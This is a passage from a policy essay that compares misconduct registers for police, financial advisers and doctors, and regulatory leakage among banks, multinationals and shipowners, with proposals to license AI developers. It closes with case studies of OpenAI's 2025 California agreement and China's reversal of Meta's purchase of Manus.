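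The stigma faded once an officer had held another job and left it voluntarily. Grunwald and Rappaport suspect that employers see these officers as redeemed. The officers' later records only partly support that view, because agencies still fired them more often than veterans with clean histories.

Job markets vary by place and year, so Grunwald and Rappaport also matched each of these officers with others whom different agencies within 50 miles hired in the following 90 days. Among officers fired from their last job, 18.6% were also fired from the new one, compared with 10.8% of their matches. Grunwald and Rappaport could not fully rule out that the agencies that hire fired officers dismiss people more readily or supervise these officers more closely. But the state opened about a third of the complaints itself, without relying on the employer, and the previously fired officers were about twice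 as likely to appear in those complaints too.

Some agencies hire dismissed officers because they never check their records. Others cannot attract anyone better, or want to avoid paying to train a recruit when an experienced officer can start at once. If the officer's conduct leads to a lawsuit, the agency may not have to pay, since the money often comes from the city's general budget.

### Dismissal by a department, discipline by the state

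In seemingly sharp contrast, Grunwald, Rappaport and Rozema (2024) concluded in *Badge of Impunity?* that the common belief that officers enjoy impunity is not always accurate. They examined 1,818 incidents of misconduct recorded by Florida's licensing board between 2000 and 2016. Discipline made officers at least six times as likely both to leave their department and to end their police career in Florida.

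*The Wandering Officer* covers everyone an agency fired, including people who failed their field training, while *Badge of Impunity?* covers officers involved in incidents serious enough to reach the state board. An incident usually reaches the board after a local agency has investigated an allegation, confirmed it and decided that it reflects on the officer's moral character, as excessive force or lying in court would. The state can then revoke the officer's licence, which bars any Florida agency from employing them.

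The studies also measure different things, so both results can be true. The sixfold increase is relative to a baseline. If 5% of officers would have ended their careers over some period anyway, a sixfold increase brings that to 30%, and the other 70% could still be working. In the earlier study, a rehiring rate of 17% means that 83% of fired officers did not return to full-time police work in Florida. Dismissal or discipline ends many careers, and the minority who come back are riskier than their colleagues.

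Newer figures also vary by offence. About 60% of the misconduct cases that Florida's authorities handled ended the officer's career, and about 30% led to suspension or probation, according to Florida Atlantic University's *Study Finds Police Misconduct ‘Hotspots’ Across Florida*, from July 2024. Fewer than half of the excessive force cases ended the officer's career.

Florida's bar on officers with revoked licences seems to hold within the state. Grunwald and Rappaport knew of no job in their data that had gone to an officer whose licence Florida had already revoked. Revocation may not be the reason, because neither study compares similar offenders with and without a licence, and someone who has committed a felony might struggle to find police work anyway. Revocation is also rare, so most fired officers can still legally work for any agency that will hire them. Florida revoked 72 police licences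 in 2011, while its agencies fired an average of roughly 400 officers a year between 1988 and 2016.

Other states had weaker systems when Grunwald and Rappaport wrote. Twenty required a criminal conviction before they could revoke a licence, and five could not revoke one at all. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have since adopted the power. States report revocations to a national index voluntarily, and only 38 did so in 2015. A 2016 Illinois law required agencies to report officers who left over serious misconduct. By 2018 they had reported 26 officers, ten of whom had found further police work. Connecticut went furthest in 2015 by forbidding its agencies to hire anyone who had been dismissed by another Connecticut agency for serious misconduct or had resigned while under investigation for it.

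### Financial advisers and a register anyone can read

Anyone can look up an American financial adviser's disciplinary history in BrokerCheck, a free database run by FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used it to follow all 1.2 million advisers registered between 2005 and 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, counting only the clearer entries, such as criminal and regulatory offences and disputes resolved in the customer's favour.

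Employers punished misconduct fairly severely. Almost half of the financial advisers with a new offence had left their firm by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. Yet 44% of those who left after misconduct found another job in the industry within a year, not far below the 52% rate for other leavers.

| Out of 100 advisers, one year later | New misconduct | No new misconduct |
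|---|---|---|
| Still at the same firm | 52 | 81 |
| At another advisory firm | 21 | 10 |
| Out of the industry | 27 | 9 |

Misconduct thus adds 29 departures from the firm but only 18 from the industry. The other 11 advisers join a competitor, so rehiring cancels a little over a third of the extra departures. Egan and colleagues write that the labour market "partially undoes" the discipline that individual firms impose. Nearly three-quarters of the offenders are still advising customers a year later, many at the firm where the misconduct took place.

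Compared with colleagues who left the same firm at the same time, advisers rehired after misconduct joined smaller, less sought-after firms that paid almost $15,000 a year less. They also spent about a month longer out of the industry on average. These losses lower W in the formula, but not by enough to deter everyone. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

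Some firms hire financial advisers whose offences are listed on a public register. Egan and colleagues found that offenders tended to join firms that already employed more offenders and were less likely to fire people for new misconduct. Misconduct was also more common at firms serving ordinary households than at those with wealthier or institutional clients, and in counties with older and less educated populations. Many of these customers may not know that the register exists. A firm that depends on them loses little business by hiring an offender, while a firm with warier customers could damage its reputation.

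A public register therefore lowers W only at venues where somebody reads it and cares. FINRA has tried to give other firms a reason to care. Since 2022, it has been able to require firms with unusually bad records to set aside money they cannot freely withdraw. The data from Egan and colleagues end in 2015, so they cannot show whether this has reduced rehiring.

### Doctors and the National Practitioner Data Bank

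American doctors have something closer to a compulsory register. Congress authorised the National Practitioner Data Bank in 1986, partly to stop incompetent doctors from moving between states without anyone discovering their past. It opened in 1990. Hospitals must report doctors whose privileges (permission to treat patients there) they restrict for more than 30 days over competence or conduct, and doctors who give up privileges while under investigation. Insurers report malpractice payments, and state medical boards report action against licences.

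Hospitals must check the Data Bank when a doctor applies for privileges and every two years after that. Patients cannot look up a named doctor. BrokerCheck is almost the reverse, since the public can search it but it relies heavily on customers and employers to act on what they find. Grunwald and Rappaport cite the Data Bank as a model for the police because it covers far more than lost licences.

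One weakness of the National Practitioner Data Bank is that hospitals control much of what goes into it. A hospital can avoid reporting a doctor by limiting a suspension to 29 days or by letting the doctor resign before it opens an investigation. The consumer group Public Citizen found in 2009 that almost half of American hospitals had never reported restricting a doctor's privileges.

State boards also fail to act on many of the reports available to them. In 2011 Public Citizen reviewed the records of 10,672 doctors whose privileges hospitals had restricted or revoked since 1990. State boards had taken no action against the licences of 5,887 of them, or 55%. Some cases may not have justified action, since a doctor can be unfit to perform a particular operation but able to do other work. But a doctor who keeps a full licence can open a private practice, where no hospital has to check the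 Data Bank.

Doctors can also escape discipline by moving to another state. In 2018 the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* and the medical news site MedPage Today identified at least 500 doctors who had been disciplined in one state and were practising in another with a clean licence. Many already held licences in several states, so they didn't need to apply for a new one. About forty states have joined an agreement that speeds up licensing across state lines. If a doctor's main state revokes their licence, they also lose any licences obtained through the agreement, but not those obtained separately.

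These counts show that some dismissed doctors find new work, but nobody has produced a rehiring rate for doctors to compare with the 17% for Florida police or the 44% for financial advisers.

What gets recorded matters as much as who must report it. Egan and colleagues note that about 1% of doctors face a malpractice case each year, similar to the yearly rate of misconduct among advisers. But malpractice cases eventually reach more than half of all doctors, whereas misconduct is concentrated among about 8% of active advisers. Of the advisers with a record, 27% had offended more than once, compared with about 2% expected by chance. A malpractice payment is therefore a weak sign that a doctor is dangerous, and an employer that rejected everyone with one would have few doctors to hire.

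### What a register of AI developers would need

Most AI licensing proposals apply to companies or models. Sam Altman, for instance, suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that an agency should license the most capable models. In 2024 BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, made a proposal closer to occupational licensing. It recommended that everyone in a high-stakes AI role be a registered professional who meets independent standards.

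A licence needs a defined occupation. Policing is easy to define because officers have legal powers that nobody else has. AI work is harder to define because companies can give the same work to a researcher, an engineer or a product manager. American licensing boards introduced an examination for professional software engineers in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it, because hardly any software job required the licence. A narrower rule could cover the people who authorise the training or release of a frontier model. It would cover Ruth but not the many thousands of programmers who only use such models.

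Employers would also have to report why someone left, including anyone who resigned during an investigation. Otherwise a company could let someone leave quietly with a good reference in return for a promise not to sue. Police departments have reportedly withheld bad references for fear of defamation claims, so Florida gives legal protection to agencies that disclose them.

A duty to consult the register would prevent a company from hiring someone without knowing their record, as Cleveland did, but the company could still read the entry and hire the person. A stronger rule could require the new employer to justify the hire to a regulator, or forbid it for a fixed period.

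Gaps in coverage would weaken the register's deterrent effect. If every employer honours the register and Ruth's best offer falls to $400,000, dismissal costs her $620,000. If one rival ignores it and offers her $850,000, the cost drops to $170,000. With a 50% chance of detection, her expected loss is $85,000, less than the $100,000 bonus for releasing the model early.

Finally, people on the register would need to be able to appeal to someone other than their former employer. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired in October 2026 still disagree about what happened, and a register without an appeal would have recorded only the company's version. The same would have happened to Barret Zoph, whose old and new employers disagreed about his conduct. A doctor can dispute a Data Bank report, but the government reviews only whether the report is accurate, not whether the hospital's decision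 was fair.

A fuller review can overturn many sanctions. Among 624 arbitration awards issued between 2006 and 2020, arbitrators ordered American police departments to reinstate officers in 46% of the dismissal cases. Some of those dismissals were presumably unjust, and others may have been too harsh by the standards of earlier cases. Grunwald and colleagues found that unions protect Florida officers from at least a quarter of the consequences of discipline, which could include both deserved and undeserved penalties.

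### Why AI researchers may be different

A licensing board can punish an officer for lying in court because everybody agrees that officers must not do it. AI developers have few settled professional rules. Ruth broke a written company policy, but if the policy had allowed the release, a board would have needed an outside standard to judge her by. Large teams also build and release models together, which makes it harder to decide whose name belongs on the register.

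The case for tracking police officers and advisers rests partly on evidence that past offenders are more likely to offend again. Nobody has comparable data on AI staff, because dismissals over safety violations are too few and too poorly documented to show whether they predict further violations. Some of these dismissals may also reflect a quarrel with management.

The labour markets differ too. Police officers rarely change employers after their first few years (Masur, Ouss and Rappaport, 2023), so a fired officer enters a market where few experienced people move. AI researchers change companies often, and recruiters approach them while they still have jobs. A dismissal that would keep an officer out of work for a year might keep a researcher out of work for a few weeks.

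Fired officers and advisers also tend to move to smaller departments or lower-paying firms. In AI, the company most eager to hire a dismissed researcher may be one of the richest in the industry, as Microsoft was in 2023. It could match the researcher's old salary and computing power, and it would have the money and lawyers to contest a ban. A register that only informs employers would probably have little effect on such a company, so the penalty would depend on whether the law could forbid the hire.

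Even a legal ban would apply only in the country that imposed it. American states have trouble keeping track of one another's doctors, despite decades of experience, a national database and a common legal system. An American register of banned researchers could bind OpenAI and Anthropic, but a researcher barred from both could still apply to Mistral in Paris or DeepSeek in Hangzhou, unless France and China agreed to recognise the ban.

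## How far banks, multinationals and shipowners escape rules by moving

Nobody has measured how much AI work moves when a country tightens its rules, but economists have measured similar shifts in older industries. Banks, multinational companies and shipowners have avoided rules by moving at least part of their business, and regulators have had decades to respond.

### Foreign bank branches in London

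A bank funds its loans partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators set minimum capital as a percentage of the bank's loans and other assets, weighted by risk. Capital is an expensive source of funding, so a bank tends to lend less when regulators raise its minimum.

A foreign bank can operate in London through a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate company that must follow British capital rules, whereas a branch is legally part of its foreign parent and follows its home country's rules. Between 1998 and 2007, home regulators typically required a minimum capital ratio of 8%. The British regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), set a separate minimum for each bank subject to British capital rules, from 8% to 23%. If it raised the minimum for one bank, a borrower could apply to a nearby foreign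 branch instead.

In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014) used confidential records on 104 regulated banks and 173 branches to estimate how much lending moved from the banks to the branches. The FSA set each bank's minimum capital requirement mostly on the basis of how the bank organised itself and reported its affairs, and hardly at all on how its loans were performing, so a fall in lending after an increase was probably due to the higher minimum. For each percentage point the FSA added, the bank's lending growth fell by 5.7 to 8 percentage points.

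The branches then lent more. When the higher minimum reduced regulated banks' lending growth by one percentage point, growth at branches serving the same industries rose by about three. The average branch lent only about a fifteenth as much as the average regulated bank, but there were more branches, so a rough estimate of leakage is

3 × (1/15) × (173/104) ≈ 0.33

If the rule cut regulated banks' lending by £100 million, branches replaced about £33 million of it.

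Aiyar and his co-authors consider this a lower bound, because companies could also have borrowed directly from abroad or sold bonds. They left out lending to households and financial firms, and their data don't cover a recession. Preliminary work by the same economists suggested that leakage was greater in banking groups that owned both a subsidiary and a branch, which could move a loan from one to the other. Such a group stays in London and keeps the customer, much as a company might stay in the EU market but redesign a product to escape the AI Act.

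### Lax rules and good courts

*Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) examines whether banks also move money between countries, using data on lending and investment from 26 countries into 120 others between 1996 and 2007. It compares the yearly growth of banks' claims on each country with surveys of that country's banking rules, allowing for differences such as income, distance and language.

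Banks' foreign claims grew faster when their home country was strict and the destination was lax. Claims on the destination with the fewest restrictions on what banks may do grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the one with the most, a large difference given average growth of 2.9%. But this is not a rate of leakage, because it does not show how much of the money would have stayed at home if the rules there had been looser.

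Causation could also run the other way, with governments changing their rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and his co-authors tried to address this by predicting each country's rules from characteristics such as latitude and ethnic mix, which should have little direct effect on bank flows. The pattern held, although latitude may be related to lending in ways they did not control for. They acknowledge that reverse causality is hard to rule out.

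They also found that lax rules attracted much more money to countries with advanced economies and strong legal protection for property and lenders. A typical difference in creditors' rights went with about 6 percentage points of extra growth, compared with 1.2 for a typical difference in how much banks must disclose. A country with lax rules and unreliable courts is therefore a poor refuge for a bank. An AI company would similarly consider whether it can get electricity and enforce its contracts, as well as the safety rules.

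### Choosing a supervisor at home

Some banks can find a more lenient supervisor without going abroad, which is known as regulator shopping. An American bank can choose between a state and a national charter, which helps determine who supervises it. State and federal examiners alternate inspections of many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same banks, and found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners.

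A supervisor may also have a financial reason to be lenient. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, an agency funded by fees from the firms it supervised. More than a tenth of the agency's revenue came from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the agency. The private AI regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would also depend on fees from the companies they oversee.

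### Profits move more easily than factories

A multinational can move profit abroad with a contract between two of its own companies, whereas moving a loan requires another lender. Suppose a German manufacturer makes €40 million a year in profit on a product. It transfers the patent to its Irish subsidiary, then pays the subsidiary €35 million a year to use it. The profit in Germany falls to €5 million, while the factory, engineers and customers stay where they were. Tax law requires the two companies to charge each other what unrelated companies would, but a unique patent has no obvious market price.

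*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) estimates how much profit multinationals move to tax havens by comparing profits with wages. Local firms in tax havens make about 30 to 40 cents of profit for every dollar they pay in wages, while foreign firms in Ireland make $8. In high-tax countries, foreign firms are slightly less profitable than local ones.

Some of the gap could be genuine, for instance if foreign firms use more machinery. Tørsløv and his co-authors calculated that differences in machinery and other capital explain at most a tenth of it. They treated most of the excess as shifted profit, which they estimated at $616 billion for 2015, or 36% of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries. Their upper estimate was 43%. A separate method, based on payments between countries for services and interest, gave similar results. American multinationals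 shifted more than half of their foreign profits, while others shifted about a quarter.

The 36% leaves out profits that companies make in their home countries, and it does not mean that governments lose 36% of their tax revenue. Forstater (2018), in *Reading the Missing Profits of Nations*, warned that people could easily misread an earlier draft's headline figure of 40% as promising more revenue than the findings supported. The 36% is also a total built up over many years of differences between tax systems, while the British banking figure measures the response to changes in one rule.

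Havens tax profits lightly, but they attract so much of them that they collect more corporate tax, relative to national income, than countries with higher rates. This puts pressure on other countries to cut their rates. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018, and Tørsløv and his co-authors attribute part of the fall to competition between countries.

Factories are much harder to move. The economist Rema Hanna (2010) studied how American multinationals responded to the Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter rules on polluting plants in counties with poor air quality. Using data from 1966 to 1999, she compared companies whose plants faced the stricter rules with companies whose plants did not. The rules led the regulated companies to increase foreign output by 9% and foreign assets by 5.3%. These companies did not favour developing countries, where pollution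 rules were often weaker.

Hanna's percentages are relative to what the companies already had abroad, so they can't be compared directly with the banking and tax figures. Still, they show a modest expansion over decades, while the companies kept operating plants in the United States. A factory owner has to find a site, build a plant and train workers before moving production, and many customers and suppliers will still be near the old plant.

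### Capital rules that follow the loan

After the 2008 financial crisis, banking supervisors closed part of the gap that foreign branches in London had used. The international agreement Basel III introduced a countercyclical buffer, extra capital that a country can demand during a lending boom and release in a downturn. Under the agreement's reciprocity rule, a bank's home supervisor must apply the buffer set by the borrower's country, up to 2.5%.

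Suppose a German bank makes 60% of its loans in Germany, where the buffer is 1%, and 40% in Britain, where it is 2%. Its German supervisor requires a buffer of 1.4% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 2%). If Britain raises its buffer to 2.5%, the requirement rises to 1.6%, whether the bank lends through a London branch or directly from Frankfurt. A borrower therefore has less to gain by switching to a foreign bank.

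Home supervisors had little reason to refuse, because the rule makes their own banks safer and other countries reciprocate. But reciprocity is automatic only for this buffer. It does not cover investment funds that lend without being banks. It also would not cover the requirements that Aiyar and his co-authors studied, because the FSA set those bank by bank. Their data end before Basel III, so they cannot show how much leakage the new rule has prevented.

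### A minimum tax and its American exemption

Tax havens had more to lose from cooperation, so other governments designed a rule that works without the havens' consent. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, led negotiations on this global minimum tax, called Pillar Two. The rule applies to multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million and aims to make them pay at least 15% tax in every country where they operate.

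If a group makes €100 million in a haven that taxes it at 5%, it owes another €10 million, leaving aside a small allowance for local wages and buildings.

1. The haven can collect the money itself through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If it doesn't, the country where the group has its parent company can collect it.
3. If that country doesn't either, other countries where the group operates can.

When all three steps work, the group pays €15 million whatever the haven does, so the haven might as well collect the extra €10 million itself.

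Several tax havens have introduced top-up taxes on multinationals. Speck (2026), in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains. He quotes a *Financial Times* interview in which Guernsey's treasury chief said that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the tax. Ireland expects its top-up tax to raise €5 billion next year and about €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026).

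More than 60 jurisdictions now apply the minimum tax. According to *全球最低税首年增收超千亿美元 未影响就业与投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, the OECD estimates that the tax raised an extra €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, its first year. That was 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate income tax. The OECD's *MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax* compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it. The companies above it paid a higher effective rate but did not clearly cut jobs or investment. However, one year is little time to close a factory, and the largest multinationals may behave differently from companies near the threshold.

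The United States never adopted the global minimum tax. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied parts of it to American companies, but dropped the idea after the other G7 countries agreed to an exemption. The OECD released the details on 5 January 2026. Other countries can no longer use the second and third steps against American groups for financial years starting in 2026 or later (EY, *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals*, 2026). The United States is the only country to have qualified for the exemption so far, and a haven's own top-up tax still applies (A&O Shearman, *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax*).

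An American company's Irish subsidiary therefore still owes the Irish top-up. But if the company books profits in a haven with no top-up tax, no foreign government can use the other two steps to collect the difference. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign income, but it averages profits across countries, so high taxes paid in Germany can offset low taxes in a haven. Havens could again have a reason to undercut 15% for American companies. The OECD has promised to review the risks by 2029, according to RegFollower, a tax news service.

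Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) reports that 147 countries signed up to the framework but that adoption is uneven, and that some companies are restructuring in ways that avoid the purpose of the rules that remain. The 2026 changes also leave more room for tax breaks based on spending or production in a country. Governments can still compete by offering these breaks, but a company has to do some real work in the country to benefit.

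### Ships that have to enter port

A shipowner can change which country is responsible for a ship's safety without changing how the ship operates. Under international law, the country whose flag the ship flies is mainly responsible, and many countries register foreign-owned ships for a fee. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register nearly half of the world's merchant tonnage. Some large registers have good safety records, but an owner who dislikes one register's standards can pay to join another.

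In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker flying the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. This practice, called port state control, has since spread to most of the world. Inspectors can detain a ship until the owner repairs it, and the Paris group can ban ships from its ports after repeated detentions. Inspectors apply the main international safety conventions even to ships whose flag country has never signed them, so changing flags does not lower the standard a ship must meet in port.

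If Rotterdam alone had detained unsafe ships, their owners could have unloaded in Antwerp instead. The members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control avoid this by applying the same rules and sharing their inspection results in a common database. They inspect the riskiest ships about twice a year and the safest only every two or three years. A ship's risk rating depends partly on its flag's detention record, so owners who choose a flag with a bad record lose more time to inspections.

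Inspections seem to improve the ships that receive them. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001 and estimated that a ship had 63% fewer defects at its next inspection. Part of that fall might have happened anyway, because a ship in unusually bad condition at one inspection is likely to be in better condition at the next.

Port state control has little effect on shipowners who can avoid the ports that enforce it. Since 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers such as India and China, often with doubtful insurance and frequent changes of flag. Many do not need to call at western European ports, where they would risk detention.

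### What predicts leakage, and how AI compares

Firms escape rules more when the regulated activity is easy to move. A company can shift profits with just a contract, but to move a factory it needs a new site and workforce. However, a strict regulator's control over something the firm still needs can matter more than how easily the activity moves. Changing a ship's flag is about as easy as changing the home of a patent, but it is little help to an owner who still has to unload in Rotterdam, where a strict regulator controls the port.

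Leakage can also occur when the destination gains nothing by being lax. When foreign banks' branches expanded in London, their home regulators had not set capital rules to attract British borrowers. The destination's gain seems to matter more for whether it later cooperates. Supervisors with little at stake agreed to reciprocity, while tax havens kept their low rates until other governments threatened to collect the difference. These lessons come from a few industries that differ in many other ways, so they are only a rough guide to what AI companies will do.

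AI has something in common with each case, but each remedy relies on something that AI partly lacks.

| Case | What AI shares with it | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Bank lending | A foreign supplier can serve customers whom a domestic one must turn away | An agreed measure of safety, like a capital ratio, that a foreign regulator could apply |
| Corporate profits | Much of the value is in intangible property that a group can assign to a subsidiary abroad | A way for a second government to make good what the first failed to collect |
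| Polluting factories | Training a frontier model takes large data centres that need land and electricity | A lasting tie to the site, since a trained model can run elsewhere |
| Ships | Developers need customers and suppliers in countries that may be strict | A moment when every copy of the product must return for inspection |

Reciprocity could work for AI if governments agreed on which tests a model must pass. A French regulator could then apply American requirements to a French model before American customers used it, much as a German supervisor applies the British buffer to British loans. Banking supervisors could start from capital ratios they had used for decades, but AI has no settled tests, so a developer could look for the country with the easiest tests.

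The minimum tax can work even if some jurisdictions refuse to join, and AI testing could work similarly. Countries with large markets could test any model that its home country had left untested and charge the developer for the work. A developer that wanted to sell in those markets would then save little by moving to a lax country. Missed taxes are easier to make up for than missed safety tests, though. If Bermuda fails to collect €10 million, another government can collect it later, but a late safety test does not undo an attack already carried out with the model.

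Any joint AI scheme would also need the United States more than the minimum tax does. The full tax rules still cover large groups based in Europe and Asia despite the American exemption, but an AI agreement that exempted American companies would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

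## What happened when AI companies moved, threatened to move or were cut off

Most of the evidence on AI companies comes from individual disputes, whereas economists who study banks and ships can work from thousands of loans and inspections. Three of these disputes are documented well enough to show what an overseer still controlled after a company considered leaving, left, or lost permission to offer a product.

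### OpenAI and California

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a social mission written into its charter. Investors had promised billions of dollars on condition that the change went through. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could stand in the way because he supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, and a nonprofit controlled OpenAI.

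In September 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort if opposition threatened the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. After the matter was resolved, Sam Altman wrote that he had told California Attorney General Rob Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. The report could still have reminded Bonta of what California would lose if OpenAI left.

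Leaving California would probably not have freed OpenAI from Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority. His powers extend to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's nonprofit was already a Delaware corporation. He could have gone to court long before the company finished moving, and Delaware's attorney general was examining the same restructuring plan. Any threat to leave therefore depended on the jobs and taxes California could lose.

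The two sides signed a memorandum of understanding on 27 October. The text from the California Attorney General (2025) shows that OpenAI got what it needed most, because Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring as long as OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information. OpenAI agreed that its safety committee could halt the release of a model, and that senior staff would meet his office every quarter. It also accepted several terms that bear on leaving:

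- The nonprofit and the new corporation will have their headquarters in California, subject to the nonprofit's mission and the legal duties of both boards.
- The nonprofit will give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state.
- The 21 days do not start until the notice contains all the material facts.
- The nonprofit will pay the reasonable cost of the attorney general's review, including outside experts.
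- A San Francisco court will settle disputes, and the memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

These terms make leaving slower and more public, but they don't prevent it. If the directors conclude that their duties require a move, the company can leave despite its promise to stay. The attorney general can use the 21 days to investigate, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would need another legal ground to stop the company.

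The notice requirement may also have a gap. It applies before the nonprofit "consents" to a relocation, but moving headquarters is not on the memorandum's list of decisions for which the corporation needs the nonprofit's written approval. OpenAI might argue that a move needing no consent needs no notice either, although the nonprofit appoints the corporation's directors and could object in other ways. The promise covers only headquarters, so OpenAI can put its next laboratory or data centre anywhere without breaking it.

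Nobody outside the negotiations knows whether the talk of leaving won OpenAI better terms, because nobody else knows what Bonta would have demanded without it. The memorandum gives some reason to think that OpenAI's presence in California was part of the bargain. It mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and it links the agreement to OpenAI's ability to expand there. But OpenAI also signed a promise to stay, which a company that had frightened an attorney general into retreat would not normally have to do. The memorandum fits better with Bonta having used a rumoured exit to obtain a weak commitment to stay.

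His position was also strongest before he signed, when OpenAI needed his agreement to restructure. Now that the restructuring is complete, OpenAI needs him less. He can reopen the matter if OpenAI misled him, but he can no longer withhold his approval over something the company does later.

### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that can browse the web, write code and carry out multi-step tasks. It runs on other companies' models. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in 2022 built the early version. Manus launched in March 2025 and quickly became famous. That spring, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in its parent company, Butterfly Effect.

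Being a Chinese company then became a handicap for Manus. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies and keep the most advanced chips out of China, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into Benchmark's investment. Chinese rules also made it hard for start-ups to move intellectual property and capital abroad. *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026) reports that Manus closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore, which let it get around both countries' restrictions. It laid off most of its roughly 120 employees in China, according to *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期* (宋, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

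By December, Manus appeared to have completed its exit from China. It had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million. On 29 December, Meta announced that it was buying the company. Fortune (2025), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, put the price at more than $2 billion. Meta promised that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would shut down its remaining operations in China.

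Ten days later China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exports, technology transfer and investment. In March, Chinese officials summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to the *Financial Times* report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). *The Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban, and the commerce ministry said it knew nothing about it.

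On 27 April the office that reviews foreign investment for national security prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports the decision in one sentence. The office gave no reasons, and Chinese law allows no appeal. The deal had closed four months earlier. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, noted that Manus's staff had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money.

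Meta said the purchase had complied fully with the law, but it carried out the order. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus's staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Three earlier investors, the technology company Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HongShan, bought Manus back for $2 billion. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus warned some customers that it would delete data they had created since 29 December, the day Meta announced the purchase. Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders in charge.

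### What China could still reach

Manus had moved its headquarters, closed its Chinese offices and sold itself to an American company, but China still had leverage over some of the people involved. Xiao and Ji lived in Singapore and could have ignored the summons, though they might then never have been able to go home safely. Once they were in Beijing, the location of the company's headquarters did not protect them.

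Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan have extensive business in China and good reason to stay on good terms with its government. That made the order to undo the sale easier to carry out, since investors with no stake in China might have refused to take the company back and return $2 billion. Meta also had a reason to avoid a long fight. It earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to foreign customers, although the order did not mention this revenue.

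The Chinese government never explained its reasoning, but officials probably based their legal argument on the company's history. Xiao still held 28% of the original Beijing company in early 2025. A Chinese disputes lawyer, writing for the legal directory Chambers, points out that the order refers to the "Manus project" rather than to any particular company. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investment made in China "directly or indirectly", so officials could treat Meta's purchase of a Singaporean company as an indirect purchase of technology developed in China. Companies can't easily evade this approach by registering elsewhere, but it also leaves founders unsure how many ties they must cut to be safe.

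China did not need Singapore's help. The Singaporean government said the affair broke none of its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns, according to a headline carried by Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). A host country that welcomes a company may still be unable to protect its founders when they travel.

The United States used a different kind of leverage in its dispute with TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is registered in the Cayman Islands and does much of its work in China. The US government could not summon ByteDance's founder to a meeting, but TikTok had about 170 million American users, and Congress threatened to shut the app out of the market unless ByteDance gave up control of the American business. In January 2026 ByteDance's stake in that business fell below 20%.

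China's order affected the sale of Manus to Meta far more than it affected the founders' careers. The founders lost the sale and months of work on combining the two companies. Song argues that Manus also missed its best opportunity, because the large model developers spent those months building agents into their own products. But the company survived, and in October it raised more than $500 million, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

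The published order prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus but did not require the company, which was already in Singapore before the purchase, to move back to China. Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, as The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June, so the government may have gained more influence than the order required.

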